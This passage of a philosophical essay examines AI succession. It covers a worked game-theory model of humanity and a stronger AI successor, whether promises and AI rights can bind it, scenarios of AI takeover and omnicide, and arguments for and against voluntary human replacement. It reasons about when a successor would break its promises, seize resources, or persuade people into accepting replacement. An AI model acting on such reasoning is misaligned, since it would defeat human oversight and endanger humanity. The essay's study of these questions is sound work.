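An example with invented numbers shows how the problem works. Call humanity the incumbent. Everything the two sides could divide between them is worth 1 in the present and 9 in the future. The winner of a war takes all that remains. The incumbent would win a war now with probability 0.7, but a war later with probability only 0.2. Either war would cost each side 0.5. By fighting now, the incumbent can expect

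0.7 × (1 + 9) − 0.5 = 6.5

If it waits, it can at best keep the whole of the present, worth 1. In the future, the successor could expect 0.8 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.7 from a war, so it will not settle for less than that. This leaves the incumbent at most 9 − 6.7 = 2.3, and waiting is worth at most

1 + 2.3 = 3.3

So the incumbent attacks. The successor can expect only 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5 from this war, and would gladly have made concessions to avoid it. If it could bind itself to leave the incumbent 5.5 of the future, the incumbent would get 1 + 5.5 = 6.5, the same as it expects from fighting, and the successor would keep 3.5.

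| | Incumbent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Peace without a binding promise | 3.3 at most | 6.7 at least |
| Peace with a binding promise of 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Any binding promise between 5.5 and 6.5 would leave both sides at least as well off as a war now would. Later, however, the incumbent could expect only 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 = 1.3 from fighting, so the successor could threaten war and offer it 1.3, keeping 7.7 for itself instead of the 3.5 it had promised to accept. Breaking the promise would gain the successor as much as 4.2, so the promise is binding only if the successor would also lose more than that by breaking it.

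The example assumes that the successor takes whatever it can get. A successor that cared about people would not want the 5.5 back, and humans who were sure of this would have no reason to attack. The example also assumes that the incumbent knows it is in decline and can act as a single party, but humanity has nearly two hundred governments, some of which would expect to gain from the successor's rise.

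Declining powers do not always fight. Around 1900 Britain let the United States overtake it and gave way in disputes over Venezuela, a Central American canal and the border of Alaska. Britain was worried about Germany, and it did not expect the Americans to take anything vital. People could be equally calm about a successor only if they knew roughly what it would want.

### What could make a promise binding?

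In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that humans and AIs with different goals start out in a prisoner's dilemma. People can switch an AI off or retrain it, and a capable AI can harm people, so each side does better by trying to disable the other, whatever the other does. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. An AI could then earn something by working for people, and both sides would have a reason to keep the peace so that they could continue trading. They think that giving AIs only a right not to suffer needless harm would change little.

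This proposal also restrains humans, which is an advantage because a successor that expects people to shut it down has a reason to attack early. An AI with property and access to a working court has less to fear. The proposal also starts small, so each side can watch how the other behaves before risking much.

Whether trade is enough to prevent a war depends on how much the successor gains from it. In the example, trade with humans would have to be worth more than 4.2 to the successor, and a war would have to destroy all of that value. A party that is better at everything can still gain from trade, as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still saves time by employing him. But the secretary's wage must cover his food and rent. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, yet the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about 3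 million by 1960, because the land that fed them was worth more for other uses. Trade is therefore a good safeguard while machines still need people, but a weak one later.

In an open letter, Chakrabarti (2025) asks future AIs to spare humanity and offers reasons that might matter even to a much stronger successor. The letter builds on one that James Miller and others wrote in 2023, and is meant to be included in AI training data. Some of its reasons are ordinary prudence. Another AI, loyal to humans, might be hiding. The successor's designers might have built in a safeguard that it cannot see, or might be testing it in a simulation. Potential partners will trust it more readily if it respects other people's property, and if it spares its makers, the machines it builds may follow the same norm and spare it. It could also learn something later that makes it want humans around, and bringing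 them back would take more resources than keeping them.

Each of these reasons is speculative, but together they could make the successor fear some chance of punishment. In the example, the successor gets 3.5 if it keeps its promise and 7.7 if it breaks the promise and goes unpunished. If punishment means losing everything, the successor does better by breaking its promise unless it thinks the chance of punishment is above about 55 per cent.

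A smaller promise is much easier to keep. Suppose the successor promises only to leave people the Earth and enough energy to live well on it, which takes a thousandth of all future resources. A chance of punishment slightly above one in a thousand would then be enough to make it keep its word. People might be satisfied with this, because most care far more about their homes and families than about distant galaxies. If a thousandth of the resources is worth 5.5 to them, they have no reason to attack. The danger of war is therefore greatest if both sides want everything, or if the successor has a use for the Earth itself.

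A gradual transfer of power could also help. If the incumbent's chance of winning fell only from 0.7 to 0.67, it could keep the present and still expect at least

1 + 0.67 × 9 − 0.5 = 6.53

from waiting, slightly more than from fighting now. A series of small steps can bring its chance down to 0.2 without ever giving it a reason to attack, provided the successor lets it keep enough at each stage. This would prevent a war, but the incumbent would finish as weak as if it had lost its power overnight. Slow decline is safer for the successor than for the people it replaces.

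One objection to all of these devices is that a much stronger party can discard them. In an 1867 treaty, the United States promised the Kiowa and Comanche that no more of their reservation would be taken unless three-quarters of the adult men agreed. In 1900 Congress opened the land to settlers anyway. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa leader, sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1903 that Congress was free to break the treaty. The Kiowa were able to go to court, but the court belonged to the stronger side. Shared institutions, such as the property law that Hanson relies on, protect the weak only while some of the strong also need them.

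### Would an honest successor stay honest?

Even a successor that means to keep its promises may not last. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that evolution applies to AI systems because they vary, designers copy features from one generation to the next, and some designs spread faster than others. Competition would then favour selfish systems, meaning those that promote their own spread at others' expense. In his example, one company tells its AI to avoid getting caught breaking the law, while a rival tells its AI never to break it. The first AI has more options, so it will usually do better, and other companies will copy it.

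Suppose that 1 per cent of AI systems break the law when they can get away with it, and that these systems spread 5 per cent faster per generation than the law-abiding ones. They would become the majority after 95 generations. That would take about 16 years if developers need two months for each generation, or four days if AI systems modify themselves every hour, as Hendrycks thinks they eventually could. By then, the systems that signed an agreement with humanity would be a minority, and the majority might not feel bound by it.

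The argument depends on who does the selecting. People have bred dogs for thousands of years, and most are gentle with their owners because people did not keep the ones that bit. Customers and regulators can likewise reject AI systems that cheat, as long as they can detect the cheating. Selection then favours honesty, or at least the appearance of it. Hendrycks accepts that the outcome isn't fixed, and suggests designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. His argument is strongest when AI systems design their own successors and nobody else can check the work.

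It also counts against some kinds of AI rights. Hendrycks expects some AIs to take on human traits that appeal to people's compassion, which could lead governments to grant them a right not to be deactivated. Taking back power from them would then be hard. The economic rights that Salib and Goldstein propose do not include this one, but an AI that can own property could pay lobbyists to push for it.

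*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical future in which AI rights fail to protect people. Robots win legal rights because people have made friends with them, then join the workforce, run for office and become most of the world's consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. The machines kill violent human protesters as pests, and most other humans starve. Humans lose because they no longer have anything the machines want to buy, even though the machines have every right that Salib and Goldstein recommend and nobody set out to exterminate humanity.

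### War over who builds the successor

People might also fight one another long before any machine was strong enough to fight them. If one country is about to build an AI that will give it lasting superiority, its rival, like an incumbent facing a stronger successor, has a reason to strike first. De Garis expected the American and Chinese defence ministries to push ahead with intelligent weapons because neither could risk falling behind the other.

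In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that states will sabotage a rival's AI project if it comes close to dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They hope this threat will deter states from seeking dominance, as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. But AI progress happens inside computers, where it is harder for a rival government to see than a missile launch. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly over weapons that turned out not to exist. A government that relied on rumours about a rival's AI could make the same mistake and attack a country with nuclear weapons. The data-centre inspections proposed in *AI 2040* would reduce this risk.

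Critch and Tsimerman describe two ways such a war could kill almost everyone. In the first, robots make countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose by fighting. They guard their borders with millions of drones. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack automatically if anyone crosses certain lines. One small violation sets off a response that crosses another line, and the exchange grows into a world war that the machines keep fighting as people die out. Politicians could stop it early on, but voters would see them as weak.

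This story requires many governments to give up the ability to call off their own weapons, an ability that soldiers and politicians have strong reasons to keep. The danger is still real, because machines can respond faster than people can think. In September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that American missiles were coming. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. A drone fleet with fixed instructions would have nobody to make that judgment.

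In the second story, companies go to war with governments. Robotics companies learn to mine, manufacture and defend themselves without outside help, and their staff become more loyal to the company than to their country. One company shoots down foreign spy drones and, without permission, attacks the country that sent them. Its government sends in the police and then the army, and companies elsewhere take up arms because they fear the same treatment. Finally, a desperate company releases a lethal disease and offers the vaccine in exchange for safety. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months.

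This version depends on a long series of bad decisions, and Critch and Tsimerman present it as a possibility that people can prevent. But the first of those decisions follow from the commitment problem. A company whose robots could defeat the police might sincerely promise to obey the law, and a government that could still seize the robots would have to decide whether to rely on that promise.

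## Would replacement be acceptable if nobody were harmed or forced?

Suppose that none of these wars happens, nobody kills or threatens anyone, and people gradually stop having children because they don't want any. The last human baby is born in 2150. Everyone alive has a good home, plenty of company and excellent doctors, and the last person dies of old age in about 2270. Conscious artificial beings, much happier than people ever were, inherit the Earth.

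This story has no obvious victim. The people who died had full lives, and the humans who might have followed them never existed, so they cannot miss anything. Anyone who thinks the outcome is wrong must argue either that something can be bad without being bad for any particular person, or that the last generations lost something despite their comfort.

### The case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that people should bring about something very like this.

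1. Engineers will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out the defects that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If people can greatly improve the lives of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who those generations are.
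4. The land, energy and materials that support humans could support artificial beings with much better lives.
5. People should therefore let the human race die out and leave its resources to artificial beings.

Shiller rules out force and suicide, and expects the last humans to have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but he does not say that anyone should be barred from having children, or even that humanity would do wrong by carrying on.

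Shiller supports the third premise with a puzzle about climate change. A country that burns cheap coal for two centuries changes where people work, whom they marry, and therefore which children are born. People who grow up in the ruined climate cannot say that the country made them worse off, because without its coal use they would not have existed. Most of us still think the country acted wrongly. Shiller concludes that we must care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be. If it is wrong to choose a worse future for a small gain, he finds it hard to see why we should have no reason to choose a better one at a small sacrifice.

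This is a good argument that future benefits count for something, but it does not show that an artificial being's happiness should count as much to us as our descendants' happiness. Shiller bases that claim on impartiality, and treats attachment to one's own species as a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. He applies this consistently, saying in a footnote that he finds it about as plausible that people should also replace all animal life on Earth. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt his premises, and he accepts that sceptics may read the paper as a proof that one of them is false.

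The argument also depends on the successors having experiences, not just being in control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Earth could support either 10 billion people with lives worth 60 units each or 50 billion artificial beings with lives worth 90 units each.

| Who gets the Earth's resources | Total value if the successors are conscious | Total value if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 600 billion | 600 billion |
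| Successors only | 4,500 billion | 0 |
| Successors, with 1 per cent left for humans | 4,461 billion | 6 billion |

Someone who simply multiplied value by probability would choose full replacement over an all-human Earth whenever the chance of consciousness was above 600 ÷ 4,500, or about 13 per cent, and so would accept up to an 87 per cent chance of a world in which nobody felt anything. But leaving humans 1 per cent of the resources would reduce the best total by less than 1 per cent, and a hundred million people would still be there if the machines turned out to feel nothing. Shiller comes close to conceding this. When he considers the objection that humans add variety to the world, he says people could keep a token number of humans in small communities. His premises may favour creating a great many artificial beings, but they give very little reason to do without the last humans.

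### What kind of successor?

Shiller assumes that designers would know what makes a life good. One opponent of successionism mocks this confidence with a story in which a "forest successionist" offers a walker something better than a forest, with plastic plants and drones in place of birds. The walker objects that real plants grow, smell nice and shelter insects. The successionist promises more of these things and calls the walker's attachment backward. The opponent's point is that nobody can list everything they value in a forest, so someone who maximises the list will probably destroy something missing from it, and love and happiness are even harder to define.

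Readers replied that a plastic forest would obviously be worse, so the story proves little about real improvements. One described a forest with trees as tall as redwoods, walkways between the branches, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The reader added that less than 1 per cent of the original forest in the eastern United States survives, so the woods Americans love today are already a replacement. But this reader would not want to replace every forest on Earth, because variety has value.

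The story is a good warning against trusting the future to anything that maximises a formula, but it is a weaker objection to a successor that people had lived beside for decades and come to admire.

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander considered what such a successor would have to be like. He began with a 2015 quarrel in which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander could imagine siding with either man. He would find it much easier to accept successors who were conscious, lived as distinct individuals, and cared about art, science and philosophy. In his optimistic version, they settle the galaxy, argue about politics and build monuments, while humans either stay on Earth or die out, perhaps because they prefer robots to human lovers.

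He doubts that engineers will get such successors by default. Consciousness may accompany only a few ways of processing information, and music may be an accident of the human brain. He also doubts that people could keep their place by merging with machines. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a computer could beat a computer alone, but now the human adds nothing.

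Alexander admits that something in him would still resist replacement even if everything went well. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and more advanced than we are, yet he would want humans to defeat them. He attributes this to people's rights to life, liberty and property, and would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if the AI did not use force. These rights explain why we may resist the fleet, but not why anyone should feel uneasy about the story of the last baby, where nobody violates them.

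### Loyalty to one's own kind

The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought people could favour humans without apology. In *The Human Prejudice* he agreed that humans have no special importance to the universe, but added that nothing does, because the universe has no point of view. People who put humans first need only mean that humans matter more to them. We try to rescue people from a burning building without first asking how intelligent they are. Racists who had to justify themselves invented claims about the intellect and morals of black people, but "they're human" is already a reason to help someone.

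Williams ends by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our culture. Some humans collaborate on principle, and others resist. The aliens then decide that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. A collaborator who trusts only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree. If he hesitated, he could not be sure that his reluctance was more than prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

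Williams shows that a person can be loyal to humanity without being wrong about the universe. His answer to the comparison with racism is weaker for successors. He argues partly that animals cannot argue back, so the only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who saw that as the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. Artificial successors could argue back, as the aliens can. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against further complaints by the philosopher Julian Savulescu, including that Williams ignores how arbitrary species membership is.

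But even an arbitrary loyalty can be harmless. Welsh speakers who raise their children in Welsh wrong no one, even if they cannot prove that Welsh is the better language. Similarly, humans could reasonably decline, out of loyalty to humanity, to disappear for their successors' benefit, though that loyalty would be a bad reason to mistreat those successors.

The AI researcher Nina Panickssery bases her case entirely on this kind of loyalty. She concedes that a theory in which only biological humans have value would be hard to justify. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers, and she would not sterilise her relatives to make room for cleverer and kinder people. She could accept very gradual improvement if each generation approved of the next. She contrasts this with a story in which llamas raised for meat by chimpanzees become intelligent and virtuous, peacefully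 sterilise the chimpanzees and take over.

One reader objected that people also have an inborn urge to hurt those who oppose them, and rightly try to suppress it. Another replied that this urge damages other things people care about, while a preference for humans need not. That is true as long as there is room for both humans and successors. But a preference gives a reason to act only to people who have it. Panickssery does not expect strangers to care more about her family than their own, though she expects most people to want humanity to continue. Her argument therefore gives the last couples in the story, who did not want children, no reason to have any.

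### What the last generations would lose

Shiller's argument requires that living people lose little, and they may lose more than he thinks. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) used "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. Bioethics Today's *The Importance of the Collective Afterlife for Human Values* describes two cases he imagined. In one, the Earth is destroyed thirty days after you die. In the other, humanity becomes infertile, so nobody dies early but no more children are born.

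Scheffler conjectured that people in either case would lose interest in much of what they now value, including medical research, political reform and perhaps even music and good food. A review of his book *Death and the Afterlife* quotes his phrase "apathy, anomie, and despair". If he is right, the last humans could be miserable despite their excellent homes.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that artificial beings could provide the afterlife we need. IEET, an institute for the ethics of technology, points out that Scheffler did not require future people to be close to us. But artificial beings could continue some projects better than others. A mathematician can hope that machines will finish her proof, but a doctor working on childhood leukaemia would have no patients left to cure, and a man who wants to pass on his grandmother's lullabies would have no child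 to sing them to.

Nobody has tested Scheffler's conjecture on a population that was dying out, and plenty of people live happily without thinking about posterity. In the story, most people willingly gave up having children, so they may not have minded much. The loss would be worst for anyone who did mind and watched everybody else stop having children.

### Who would have to agree?

The story requires every couple on Earth to make the same choice. If 95 per cent of people stopped having children and 5 per cent carried on, the 5 per cent would number over 400 million, probably more than the whole human population in the year 1000. They could also grow quickly, as the Amish have, roughly doubling in number every twenty years. A community in which couples had four children could stay about the same size even if half the children in each generation left. A voluntary succession would therefore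 almost certainly leave some humans alive. Since Shiller rules out force, his plan would probably end in coexistence.

A majority could not fairly impose complete replacement on everyone. Majorities can fairly settle tax rates, partly because the losers can campaign to change them back, but nobody could undo the end of the species. Sweden's sterilisation laws had broad support in parliament, but officials still wronged the women who signed under pressure. A vote to end all human births would take the same freedom from everyone who disagreed. The majority could still decline to have children and leave its own property to machines, even though the minority would then live in a smaller and stranger human world.

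The unborn cannot vote either, but it is unclear whether they have a claim. If possible people could complain about not existing, both the humans who were never born and the artificial beings who would never exist if humans kept the Earth would have a grievance, so their complaints would not settle which group should exist. Children born during the change are different because they will have to live with it. The baby born in 2150 will never see a younger child, and nobody can ask her beforehand whether she minds. Like the children of Oneida, she will grow up in an experiment her parents chose.

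Consent is also doubtful if the successor persuaded people to give it. Carlsmith holds that it matters how someone changes another person's values, and that active consent, understanding and the freedom to stay out all count for a lot. He would let others try to change his values with thought experiments, but not by directly adjusting his brain as engineers adjust an AI system in training. A very persuasive successor might make this distinction less clear, because its arguments could convince almost anybody, whether or not they were sound.

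Suppose that voters left to themselves would approve a good replacement 70 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. Their approval would be useful evidence that a replacement was good, since they would approve a good one three and a half times as often as a bad one. If the successor's campaigning raised the two figures to 95 and 90 per cent, approval would provide almost no evidence. A culture produced largely by machines could have the same effect over decades, as part of gradual disempowerment.

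Persuasion does not always invalidate consent, since doctors persuade patients to have operations they need. But a successor that persuaded people to accept replacement would itself inherit the Earth. English law has long been suspicious of gifts to people who have great influence over the giver. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), the Court of Appeal considered the case of a woman who had joined a religious sisterhood and given money and shares to its head. Nobody had threatened her, but the sisterhood's rules discouraged her from seeking outside advice. The judges thought she could have recovered what remained if she had asked sooner. By that standard, people deciding whether to accept a successor would need advice from someone the successor did not influence, which might be hard to find once most advisers were machines.

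### One generation choosing for all the others

Even if everyone alive agreed to be replaced, they would be deciding for every later generation. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis argued that humanity's power over nature is always some people's power over others. Parents and teachers have tried to shape children for thousands of years, and he was thankful that the children had frustrated most of their plans. But he thought that if eugenics and psychology ever became fully effective, one generation, or rather a few hundred planners within it, would decide what everyone afterwards was like. Later people might have wonderful machines, but the planners would already have decided how those people would use them.

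Lewis also thought that these planners, whom he called the Conditioners, would have only their impulses to guide them. They would see conscience as a product they could manufacture, so they could not rely on it to decide what to make. The designers of an artificial successor would have even more power over what they made than the Conditioners, since they would not have to start from human nature.

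Carlsmith takes the worry seriously, because people who work on AI alignment hope to shape the values of minds that may run the future. But he thinks Lewis confuses creating someone with changing someone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. You push the boulder towards another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy. You have chosen what Bob is like, but you have not enslaved him. He is glad to exist, and he acts for his own reasons as freely as someone whose character came from chance. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain would be very different.

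He also denies that planners who don't believe in objective morality must rely on impulse. Someone who loves joy has a good reason not to make himself love cruelty instead, even if he could, because he does not want a cruel world.

These replies show that designed successors need not be slaves. Carlsmith points out that they are less reassuring about current AI systems, because developers repeatedly adjust a system that may already have values of its own. The replies also do not remove Lewis's worry about concentrated power. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Carlsmith does not think leaving the future to chance is always better, since nature produced smallpox, but he wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice.

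### Preventing a successor for ever

A generation that banned every possible successor for ever would also be making a choice for all later ones, and enforcing the ban could take a great deal of coercion. Suppose there is a chance of one in a thousand each year that somebody evades it. Over a thousand years, the chance that somebody succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 10 per cent, inspectors would have to cut the yearly risk to about one in 9,500. If computers and gene editing also became cheaper, inspectors might have to search homes as well as laboratories.

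A permanent ban could also strengthen the wish for control that Carlsmith (2024), in a lecture, traced to distrust of nature and of other minds. Someone who began by protecting humanity from machines could end up wanting permanent power over other humans.

Defenders of a ban can reply that forbidding people to build something is different from remaking them. Chemists who make nerve gas can go to prison, but the law leaves their characters and families alone. Carlsmith draws a similar line between restraining conduct and changing minds. We imprison murderers without reprogramming them to be kind. He would allow someone to use a drug that permanently changed a Nazi's character if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children, but he would view the drug very differently if the target were a law-abiding woman who liked stacking boxes of paperclips in her backyard.

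The reply works well for machines that could take control from everybody, because whoever builds one endangers people who never agreed to the risk. It is weaker for a woman who wants to improve her own memory or edit her embryos. A ban on editing embryos would give the state a say in what kind of children people may have, as the eugenics laws did. And if a government tried to make any ban permanent by raising children who were unable to want a successor, it would itself be forcing a transformation.

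Requiring each generation to renew the ban would avoid that last problem, because a later generation could lift it. People who wanted to build a successor would still face prison while the ban lasted, and if artificial lives would be better than ours, a hundred-year ban would delay them by a hundred years.
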